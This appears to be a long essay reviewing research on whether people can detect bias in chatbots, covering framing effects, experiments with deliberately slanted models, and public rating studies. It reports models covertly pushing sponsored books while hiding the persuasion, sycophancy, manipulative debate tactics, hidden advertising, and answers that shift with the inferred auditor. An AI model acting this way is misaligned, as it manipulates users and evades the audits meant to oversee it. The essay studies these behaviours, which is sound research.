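Framing is the way someone presents a question or its background without changing the facts. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain one. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22% chose it.

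In 2004, James Druckman tested whether framing still affects people's choices when they also read the opposite frame or discuss the problem with others. He gave participants several framing problems, each in one of two frames. Those who read one frame and answered alone showed the usual framing effect. Others read both frames, or discussed the problem before answering, either with people who had read the same frame or in a mixed group. Reading both frames or talking in a mixed group greatly weakened the effect and often removed it. Discussion among people who had read the same frame reduced the effect less.

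This makes sense, because someone in a mixed group is likely to point out that saving 200 people means letting 400 die. In the housing case, half the panel might read in their briefing that the chatbot mentions the tribunal in 40% of its replies to tenants, and the other half that it leaves the tribunal out of 60%. Members would probably soon realise that both briefings describe the same chatbot.

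However, the frames have to be mixed. A panel of tenants and landlords who have all read the same briefing is in some ways a single-frame group, even if the organisers recruited it carefully. Its members may bring other ways of seeing the issue from their own lives, but the organisers can't count on this.

Spada and Vreeland cite several laboratory studies, including Druckman's, in which framing had less effect when people had to give reasons for their choices. Yet the students in their own experiment had to justify their preferences, and the moderators still influenced them. Perhaps giving reasons helps people see through a change of wording but protects them less from a new argument.

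### Briefings and the choice of question

The Tanzanian video shows that a briefing need not push people towards a conclusion. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script or approved it. But the experiment had no slanted video, so it can't show what effect one would have had. It also can't show whether a slant that has no effect on people who only watch a video would affect them once they began to discuss it. The Finnish experiment can't answer either question, because every group had the same material.

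The order of questions can also change answers. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries. About 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters. The earlier question probably made people think about treating both sides equally.

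Likewise, a panel might judge the missing tribunal more harshly if it is first asked whether a chatbot should treat tenants and landlords equally. A deliberative poll can still measure how much opinions changed if it asks the same questions in the same order before and after the discussion. But the final percentages, which are usually the figures organisers announce, may depend on that order.

The choice of question may matter even more. In Tanzania, a think tank and the researchers convened experts and political leaders, who settled on six broad policy questions before any member of the public discussed them. One of the Yale experiment's researchers attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where ordinary residents help decide how the city spends money. He saw moderators steer the discussion by controlling the agenda, interrupting and making threats.

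None of the experiments described here varied who chose the question, so they can't show how much this matters. The housing chatbot shows how it could. A panel asked by the company whether the replies are accurate and polite will say yes, while a panel asked by a tenants' group whether the replies tell tenants what they need to know may well say no. Both panels could be right, but only the second would have had a reason to notice that the replies leave out the tribunal.

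### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

The most direct way to frame an audit is to tell participants what is wrong with the model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such messages affect people who talk to a chatbot. The participants were 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In a short conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade each of them of the economists' view.

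Before the conversation, the researchers randomly gave each person one of four messages:

- Nothing.
- A general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data may lean towards the political party that the person opposed.
- The same partisan warning, with information about donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

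The researchers measured agreement with the mistaken claim on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message, but only by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning therefore made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 40%. It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their claim from 34% to 22%. The general warning had no detectable effect.

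People who saw the longer partisan warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. In the two partisan warnings, the researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. These warnings made both groups more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, even though everyone talked to the same model, with the same instructions to persuade them.

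This is worrying for audits because it suggests that people can find the bias they expect. It does not prove that their judgement became worse, since participants did not have to distinguish biased replies from sound ones, and the experiment therefore measured neither hits nor false alarms. They may also have been right to argue more with a chatbot that really was trying to change their minds.

Still, a warning could plausibly make people more willing to flag replies without making them better at telling which ones to flag. Ben, from the earlier example, flagged 14 of 20 slanted bundles and 4 of 20 sound ones, for a *d*′ of 1.4. After a warning, he might flag 17 slanted bundles and 7 sound ones, which would leave his *d*′ at 1.4. If only one bundle in ten were slanted in real use, the share of his flags that were correct would fall from 28% to about 21%.

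More specific advice could have a different effect. If the organisers told Ben to count how often each bundle mentions the tribunal, he might well distinguish the bundles better, which would raise his *d*′. But they would also have told him what to look for, and he might pay less attention to other problems. A label on a single reply, such as "Sponsored", is different again because it marks only some replies.

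An organiser can find out what effect a warning has by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the participants and showing everyone a mix of sound and slanted replies. If the warned half flags more of the slanted replies but not more of the sound ones, the warning has helped. If it flags more of both, neutral instructions are probably safer, unless missing a problem would be much worse than investigating a false alarm.

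## Experiments with slants planted in a model

Researchers usually plant a slant by giving the model a hidden instruction, before the conversation starts, to favour a product or a political party. The participant sees only the replies, and the researchers then ask whether anything seemed biased. Because the researchers know whether they planted a slant, these experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether lay participants can notice one, though not on whether they can judge it.

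### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from an online catalogue. Unknown to most of them, a program had marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored. It picked these at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and recommended five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot behaved in one of four ways:

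- It showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- It tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.
- It tried to persuade them while hiding the attempt.
- It tried to persuade them openly. The researchers warned these participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a label.

After choosing a book, but before learning what the study was about, participants said whether the recommendations had seemed biased. Those who said yes then looked at a list of everything the system had recommended and picked out the books it had seemed to favour.

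People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% picked one, but only 22.3% said the recommendations seemed biased. With the chatbot that hid its efforts to persuade, 40.7% picked one, but only 14.6% reported bias.

The people who did notice were usually right about which books were sponsored. Of the books they named, 80.1% were sponsored when the chatbot did not hide its persuasion, and 68.0% when it did. Most of the others suspected nothing.

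The chatbot slanted its recommendations mostly through emphasis and rarely made false claims about sponsored books. It praised them warmly and linked them to the reader's tastes, while giving the other books caveats or a flat sentence or two. People were most likely to end up with a sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the chatbot used, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that much of the influence came from how the chatbot described the books it was not promoting.

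Someone who knew what to look for could find these tactics in the text. Two researchers separately coded 75 book descriptions using a written list of tactics. Their agreement averaged 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least, at 0.67, on whether a description was unduly flat, so faint praise was harder to identify than exaggeration, even for trained coders.

The housing chatbot also slants its answers through what it emphasizes. The book buyers could compare the sponsored book's description with four others on the same screen, but tenants can't make a similar comparison because they never see what the chatbot tells landlords.

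Warnings and labels helped less than one might expect. In the group that had both, 39.9% said the recommendations had seemed biased. Salvi and colleagues give this group an accuracy score of 35.1%, but they scored everyone who reported no bias as zero. Of the books named by the 160 people who did report bias, 87.3% were sponsored.

The wording of the question probably matters here too. Someone could see the label and know which books the chatbot was promoting, but judge the slant acceptable because the shop had been open about it, and so answer that the recommendations were not biased. Salvi and colleagues instead propose that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. A single yes-or-no question about bias cannot distinguish between these explanations.

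### Why hit rates are not enough

d′ cannot be calculated for these results because the system promoted something in every version of the experiment. The calculation needs a false-alarm rate, which here would be the share of people who report bias when the system treats all books alike. Without that rate, the 22.3% hit rate is hard to interpret. d′ would be about 1.3, which is fairly good, if 2% of people would call an even-handed chatbot biased, but it would be 0 if 22.3% would.

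The closest substitute for a false-alarm rate is the 10.7% of users who reported bias in the chatbot that put the sponsored book first but described it neutrally. Using that rate gives a d′ of about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.2 for the one that hid its efforts. The true values may be higher, because some of the 10.7% may have spotted the placement. Of the books they named, 37.6% were sponsored, more than the 20% expected from guessing.

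This substitute does not work for the warned group, because the warning could lead people to report bias. If a quarter of them would have called an even-handed chatbot biased, their d′ would be about 0.4, slightly lower than without a warning. If only a tenth would have, it would be about 1. The researchers would have needed to give the same warning to people using an even-handed chatbot to find out whether it made people better at noticing bias.

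### Debates with a manipulative speaker

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did include a clean condition in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They studied AI debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right. Some researchers hope to use these verdicts to train models on questions that people cannot easily check.

Each of 369 participants read one written debate about a detective story. One speaker accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one speaker used a manipulative style. There were four of these:

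- anchoring, which here meant organising the whole argument around facts from the opening;
- logical fallacies;
- needless jargon;
- padding, which made the same case at greater length.

The researchers gave each style to the truthful speaker in half of the manipulated debates and to the other speaker in the rest. A comparison group of 72 people read debates in which neither speaker used any of these styles.

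Participants first said who they thought was guilty. Only then did the researchers explain what they meant by bias and ask how noticeable it had been. Between 49.3% and 61.1% of people reported bias in the manipulated debates, depending on the style. In the clean debates, 48.6% did. For anchoring, where the hit rate was 56.8%,

$$d' = z(0.568) - z(0.486) \approx 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21$$

This is close to no ability. With just over 70 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 either way, so the true value could be zero or as high as 0.6. Each person judged only one debate, so this d′ describes the whole sample. If some people complain more readily than others, pooling their answers lowers d′, and a typical individual may be slightly better than this.

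Almost half of the people who read a clean debate reported bias. One likely reason is that the researchers asked how noticeable the bias was just after defining it, which implied that there was some. Another is that both speakers were trying to win. The researchers told participants that arguing for one side did not count as bias, but it is easy to find something unfair in an advocate's speech.

Participants found more specific questions harder. Only 29.6% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly said which speaker was more biased, and 11.1% identified the style. Of the 164 people who reported bias in these debates, 88 (54%) named the right speaker. A random choice between the two speakers would be right 50% of the time, though participants could also answer "both", "neither" or "not sure". The book buyers who reported bias were much better at saying where it was.

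The manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the speaker who used them. Speaking order, which nobody had meant to study, had a larger effect. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful speaker went first and 41% of the time when that speaker went second. In the clean debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Clean cases can therefore still contain slants that the researchers did not plant, and some apparent false alarms may be reactions to something real.

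Confident participants were no better at finding the culprit. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half of the time, and experience of judging debates did not help either. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were correct 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues did not tell anyone to look for physical evidence, so the difference may only reflect which stories had clearer clues or which people read more carefully.

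### Politically slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants asked the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. They also played a mayor dividing spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans, and discussed the budget with the chatbot before making a final decision.

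The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. After both tasks, participants were asked whether the chatbot had seemed biased, with no option to say they were unsure. Among those who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was definitely or probably biased.

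The paper does not give the corresponding figure for the neutral chatbot, but it can be estimated from an earlier version, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, in which 64% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans answered correctly. These percentages appear to cover all participants and to count "no" as the correct answer for people who used the neutral chatbot. If so, about 195 people answered correctly. Of these, 101 had correctly reported a slant, which leaves 94 who correctly said that the neutral chatbot was unbiased. About 112 people used the neutral chatbot, so roughly 18 of them, or 16%, wrongly reported a slant.

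That would make d′ about 1.1, far higher than in the debates. The estimate deserves limited weight because it depends on how one reads two ambiguous percentages. Still, a fairly high value would not be surprising, since most Americans know what a partisan argument sounds like and the slants were strong. On a political questionnaire, the neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model now, and a newer one might follow the same instructions more smoothly.

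### Flattery and hidden advertisements

Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They had 24 novices work on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Twelve of the novices noticed no difference.

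Twelve of the 24 participants noticed no difference between the two chatbots, which is discouraging because comparing two chatbots should be easier than judging one alone. But with so few participants, the true share who would notice no difference could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The difference that the other 12 noticed may also have been something other than the flattery.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. Their 179 participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

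Satisfaction ratings were also uninformative in the book experiment. Participants gave the overall experience an average of 4.16 out of 5 both when the chatbot described books neutrally and when it pushed the sponsored ones. A company that relied on customer ratings to find slants like these would probably miss them.

### Detection rates compared

The table shows the share of people who reported bias in the three experiments that published suitable figures.

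| Experiment | Planted slant | Warning beforehand | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot promotes sponsored books | No | 22.3% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot promotes them and hides it | No | 14.6% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot promotes them openly | Yes, with labels | 39.9% | Not measured | Unknown |
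| Liu and colleagues | Anchoring | No | 56.8% | 48.6% | 0.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Logical fallacies | No | 53.9% | 48.6% | 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Jargon | No | 49.3% | 48.6% | 0.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Padding | No | 61.1% | 48.6% | 0.3 |
| Fisher and colleagues | Liberal or conservative chatbot | No | 54% | About 16% (estimate) | About 1.1 |

The people who read padded debates reported bias about half the time, whether or not anyone had planted it. Few book buyers reported bias, but those who did could usually point to the right books. Counting only hits ranks the debate readers best and the book buyers worst, which is the same mistake that ranked Ana above Carla in the earlier example.

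The questions also differed between experiments. The book buyers answered yes or no, the debate readers used a seven-point scale, and the chatbot users chose among four degrees of certainty. Some of the variation in the table probably comes from these differences, so the results do not show that political slants are several times easier to notice than padding.

Participants seem to have noticed a slant more easily when they knew what to expect from an unbiased model. Someone who has followed politics for years knows roughly what a neutral answer about school spending would look like, but few people know how enthusiastic a fair chatbot would be about a particular novel, or how often a fair debater uses legal terms. On this view, tenants would find the housing chatbot's slant very hard to notice, because they don't know how often a fair adviser would mention the tribunal. None of the experiments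 tested this explanation directly.

### Noticing a slant and resisting it

Noticing a slant may not stop it from influencing people. Fisher and colleagues found that slanted chatbots changed how participants divided a budget. On average, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut schools' share of the money by 5.7 percentage points, and Republicans with the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. The researchers then tested whether people who had recognised the slant were swayed less than those who had not. They found no significant effect in any of 12 tests, and concluded that recognising the bias did not reduce its influence.

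Their method makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. For the political topics, they counted conservative shifts as positive and liberal shifts as negative, and they added recognition to the analysis as a single term. If recognising a slant halved its influence, people who recognised the conservative chatbot's slant would shift by 1 point instead of 2, and people who recognised the liberal chatbot's slant would shift by −1 instead of −2. Recognition would lower the first number and raise the second, so the two effects would cancel out and the analysis would show no effect. The budget tests have the same problem. Fisher and colleagues also warn that their sample may have been too small, and that they could not randomly assign people to recognise the slant.

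The debate experiment found some sign that recognizing manipulation protects people from it. People who correctly identified the manipulative speaker sided with that speaker 47.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. But participants gave their verdict before they answered the questions about bias. Someone who had already decided that a speaker was wrong may have been more inclined to call that speaker biased, which would produce the same difference.

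Identifying the manipulative speaker also did not help people find the culprit. People who identified the speaker were right about the culprit 52.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the others. This makes sense, because the manipulative speaker was telling the truth in half of the debates. A reader who distrusts every padded argument will reject some true conclusions along with false ones. Likewise, a tenant who ignores all of the housing chatbot's advice after discovering that it favours landlords may miss a correct warning about a deadline.

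The book experiment offers better evidence in one respect, because the researchers decided who received the warning and labels. These raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. The share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels and warnings are not enough to protect consumers.

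That may be right, but noticing could still protect people. Suppose the warning fully protected the additional 17.6% of people who reported bias and had no effect on anyone else. Those people would then choose sponsored books 20% of the time instead of 61.2%. The overall share would fall by 0.176 × 41.2, or about 7 points, which is close to the 5.7 that the researchers observed. The result could therefore mean that noticing does little to protect people, or that it protects them well but the warning made too few people notice. The researchers also ran the two versions a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

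Warnings worked better in the experiment on economic beliefs described earlier, where telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed made it up to 28% less persuasive. Perhaps people resist a political opponent more than a shop, or care less about which novel they read than about politics.

After the task, the researchers told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. Among people who had used the persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%, so most who had wanted their book still did. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to resist the persuasion, since the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books and a sponsored one could be a good choice. It would be more worrying if people stuck with a poor pension or a letter to their landlord after learning that the advice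 was slanted.

### Differences between users and auditors

The participants in these experiments were trying to find a book, solve a mystery or finish a budget, and only the book buyers who received a warning had any particular reason to suspect the model. Someone whose job is to look for a slant might find more, but might also raise more false alarms, as the debate readers did once the researchers had mentioned bias. The low hit rates are good evidence that ordinary users will miss many slants, but weaker evidence about people who set out to find them.

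The exchanges were also short. The book study took about 11 minutes in total, and people sent the political chatbots an average of five messages. Longer use might give people more chances to notice a pattern, or lead them to trust the model more. Even a very long conversation would not be enough to detect a slant like the housing chatbot's.

The participants also differed from the general public. In the book experiment, 61% had at least a bachelor's degree and three-quarters used an AI assistant at least several times a week. If education and familiarity with AI help people notice a slant, the general public would do worse than these participants.

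The experiments may have made the task too easy, because the researchers directly instructed the models to promote a book or a party, and the results were often blatant. A slant that arises by accident during training could be weaker and less consistent. The book chatbot that hid its efforts may be a better guide to such cases than the openly enthusiastic one, though it was still following an instruction to persuade.

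Every participant in these experiments also judged alone whether the model was biased, so the results don't show whether a group would do better after discussing it. Discussion helped groups catch lies in some of the experiments described earlier, but those were lies told on video, which are quite different from faint praise for a novel.

Discussion may help with the books. If 25 people each used the persuasive chatbot and each had a 22.3% chance of noticing, at least one of them would notice over 99% of the time. That person could show the others how the descriptions differed, and they could check their own conversations for the same thing. But the panel would need to check each complaint, because if each person also had a 10.7% chance of complaining about a chatbot that described every book neutrally, at least one of the 25 would complain about it 94% of the time. A panel that accepted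 every complaint would condemn almost every chatbot it examined, but it would almost never find the slant if it required a majority to have noticed independently.

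## Studies in which the public rates model behaviour

In a rating study, researchers collect replies from models that the public already uses, without planting any misalignment in them. They hide which company made each model and ask people what they think of the replies. This is closer to real use than a test with a bookshop chatbot given hidden instructions. But because researchers have no record of which replies are actually misaligned, they can describe how the replies strike people but can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

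### Turning choices into a ranking

People use rating scales differently, and one person's 7 out of 10 for fairness may be another's 5. Many studies therefore show two items side by side and ask which has more of some quality. A statistical model then converts the choices into a score for each item. The usual one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that the share of people who choose item A over item B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

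$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Suppose 100 residents read replies from two housing chatbots, A and B, and 75 say that A's reply favours landlords more than B's. A's score is then ln(75/25), or about 1.1, above B's. If 60 out of another 100 residents say that B's reply favours landlords more than C's, B's score is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, above C's. A is therefore about 1.5 above C, and the statistical model predicts that 82% of people would say A's reply favours landlords more than C's, although nobody has compared the two. Zheng (2025) uses the same formula to place political parties from left to right.

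The scores are only relative. They could be the same whether all three chatbots strongly favour landlords or none does, so researchers who want to know whether a model is neutral have to ask about that separately. The method also assumes that people are judging one quality. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 paper on disagreement between raters, says that comparisons of this kind tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking replies.

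### How Americans see the politics of 24 models

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them head to head. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 assessments in total, about 18 per person. Participants also said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, so the results have a neutral point.

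*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

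One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people saw the answer as left-leaning. Many Americans could probably supply the missing arguments themselves, but a tenant who has never heard of the housing tribunal couldn't add it to an answer that left it out.

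When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and of higher quality. This suggests that the ratings depend on the text of an answer and not just on people's general opinion of AI. However, the neutral answers also used more words such as "balance" and "complex", so a model might seem more neutral by adding such words while still presenting arguments selectively.

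### What agreement between the parties shows

Most of the time, Democrats did not rate left-leaning answers as neutral, which suggests that people don't call an answer slanted only because they disagree with it. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the study that used models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five main models, and again saw less of it than Republicans did. Party clearly affects how much slant people see, but doesn't fully explain it.

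Agreement between the parties is good evidence of a shared perception, but weaker evidence that the answers depart from a proper standard of neutrality, because both parties could be reacting to something else. For example, if Americans associate a correct statement about the climate with Democrats, members of both parties might call it left-leaning. Hall warns that correct answers may not seem neutral and that neutral-seeming answers may not be correct. He adds that people may see a model as biased even if it says it is just giving the facts.

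This is less of a problem for the death penalty, where people can accept the same facts and still disagree about which values matter most. But such questions have no correct answer to compare the models with. Hall acknowledges this and proposes basing models' default behaviour on how the public sees them. That reference standard is debatable, because the ratings are first reactions and people might judge differently after reflection.

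### Approval of newer models

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead asked whether people on opposite sides of an issue approve of a reply equally. They call a reply neutral if no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if it has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval among all replies that meet this first condition. The first condition rules out replies that both sides dislike equally.

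The researchers took 200 questions, ranging in tone from neutral to angry, from Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues and collected eight replies to each question. Five came from the default versions of leading models of early 2026. The other three came from GPT-5.4, which was told to argue one side, argue the other, or give a paragraph to each. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four issues, read one reply on each, and rated it on seven statements such as "I approve of this AI response." The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

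| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative arguments only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal arguments only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five default models were more popular with liberals. The exception, xAI's Grok, was about equally popular with both sides, but its approval was fairly low. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other reply pleased one side more than Grok's did without pleasing the other less. Replies that presented both sides were the most neutral on 60% of issues. Some people still objected to them, including a participant opposed to school vouchers who wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin."

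The averages also hide differences between issues. On school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech, most of the default models were more popular with conservatives. An auditor who asked only about those two issues would have reached the opposite conclusion about the models' politics.

The results are a problem for anyone who wants to use public ratings to detect bias. People's answers about approval, bias, fairness and whether a reply included their own view were so closely correlated that Stray and colleagues think the questions all measure much the same thing, which the researchers call ideologically motivated approval. Someone who calls a reply biased may largely be saying that they dislike it.

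The one-sided replies show this more clearly because they were, in effect, deliberately slanted. People found a one-sided reply they agreed with about as fair as one that gave both sides. On average, they rated the balanced reply lower on fairness by 2% or less.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Democrats noticed left-leaning slants, but the difference may be due to the task. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked which way an answer leaned, and a Democrat can say "left" without criticising it. They also showed answers side by side, whereas Stray and colleagues' participants read one reply per issue and had nothing to compare it with. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but both give some reason to ask people which way an answer leans before asking whether it is fair.

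### How much depends on the measure

Results for Grok have varied widely. In the late summer of 2025, Americans rated it the most left-leaning of the main models. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's automated test had given Grok 4 96% for even-handedness, slightly above Anthropic's own model. A few months later, Stray and colleagues found almost no political lean in Grok 4.1. The three assessments used different questions and definitions of bias, so their results can't show whether the model itself changed.

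Tests that don't ask the public also give conflicting results. In a Washington Post investigation, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A reply to the investigation, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, found only a slight left lean under conditions its author considers fairer and more realistic.

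Rating studies can also miss slants that depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that models' answers to political questionnaires partly reflect what they infer about who is testing them. The answers researchers collect may therefore differ from those a voter gets.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. In preliminary results from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers about voting recommended a candidate.

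Two AI judges rated these answers, so the study doesn't show whether the users noticed the slant. A difference this small would be hard for anyone to see. A panel that read one standard answer to each question could not have detected it at all, because the slant, like the housing chatbot's, existed only in differences between the answers given to each user.

### A crowd that ranked cases of bias

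In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for implicit bias in AI agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf, for example by booking appointments. Implicit bias here means choices that vary with a person's race, gender or politics even though the model expresses no prejudice. The researchers counted these differences themselves and asked the public which ones mattered.

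1. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario from everyday life with two reasonable actions. In one, a stranger tries the handle of your front door, and you can speak through the doorbell or set off a siren.
2. The model invented 20 characters from each group and chose an action as each of them.
3. The researchers took the share of each group that chose a given action, and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The siren went off for 16 of the 20 female characters and 3 of the 20 male ones, a gap of 0.65.
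4. They kept the scenario if chance was unlikely to explain the gap. Otherwise the model could try again with a new one.

This produced 506 cases, but the number doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers kept searching until they found gaps. When they reran 306 of the cases on two other companies' models, groups' choices tended to follow the same order in more than 90% of them, so most of the gaps were probably not flukes.

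The researchers then showed pairs from these 306 cases to 500 American adults, who chose which case in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. There are 46,665 possible pairs, but the participants made only 8,010 choices, so the researchers ranked the cases with the Bradley–Terry model.

On pairs that the researchers showed repeatedly, participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50% of the time. This seems to be agreement between different people, since the procedure avoided showing anyone the same case twice. It sounds like almost no agreement, but the figure is easy to misread. If a share *p* of people would choose the more popular case in a pair, two of them will agree with probability

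$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For this to equal 0.529, *p* must be about 0.62. A typical pair would therefore split people about 62 to 38, a majority that becomes clear only when many people choose.

With about 50 comparisons per case, the analysis identified 36 cases with significantly higher priority than average and 34 with significantly lower priority. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, they got 17 such cases on average, which appears to count both kinds together, since 5% of 306 is about 15. So most of the 70 differences are probably real, but perhaps a quarter are due to chance. The order of the other 236 cases is largely uncertain.

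### What the crowd cared about and what it let pass

The size of a gap had little effect on the priority people gave it. Larger gaps got higher priority only in cases about political views, where the correlation was only 0.26. People gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. The highest-ranked case was about whether characters of different races joined a conversation while waiting for a job interview. The lowest-ranked was about who reads the final page of a picture book at bedtime.

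Participants who explained their choices often treated the simulated behaviour as a claim about real people and asked whether it seemed plausible. One objected that the siren case made women look frightened of anyone at the door, while another thought it realistic that a woman would prefer the siren. Another participant rejected a case in which male characters called caregivers more often, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure."

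In 13 explanations, participants endorsed a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and in nine they rejected one because it contradicted a stereotype. People can therefore accept a stereotype because they believe it and criticise a departure from it. These counts are small, and all 451 explanations came from 88 people, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But this pattern may help explain why cases about gender got the lowest priority overall.

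The participants came from a paid online pool, and 45% called themselves liberal and 23% conservative. Balancing the sample politically would help if liberals and conservatives made different mistakes, but it would do little to correct a stereotype that both groups share.

In this audit, participants judged cases that the researchers had already found. They read a description of the largest difference in each case and knew that it was statistically significant. Every case involved bias, so the audit could not measure how often participants would see bias where there was none. Participants also could not say that both cases were harmless, or that both were serious. The ranking could help an organiser decide what to investigate first, but it doesn't show that participants would have found any of these cases by reading transcripts.

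### When disagreement is noise

Suppose 100 residents compare two replies about a deposit and split evenly on which is fairer. The Bradley–Terry model would give the replies equal scores, whether the split is noise or reflects a real conflict. The replies might be so similar that people are more or less guessing, and half of them would change their answer next week. Or 50 tenants might firmly prefer the reply that mentions the tribunal, while 50 landlords firmly prefer the one that suggests a letter.

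Asking the same people twice is the most direct way to tell conflicting preferences from inconsistent choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about people, ten participants repeated their choices between pairs of replies after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people are this inconsistent, even two people with identical tastes would agree only about 68% of the time, so that level of agreement would not indicate a conflict.

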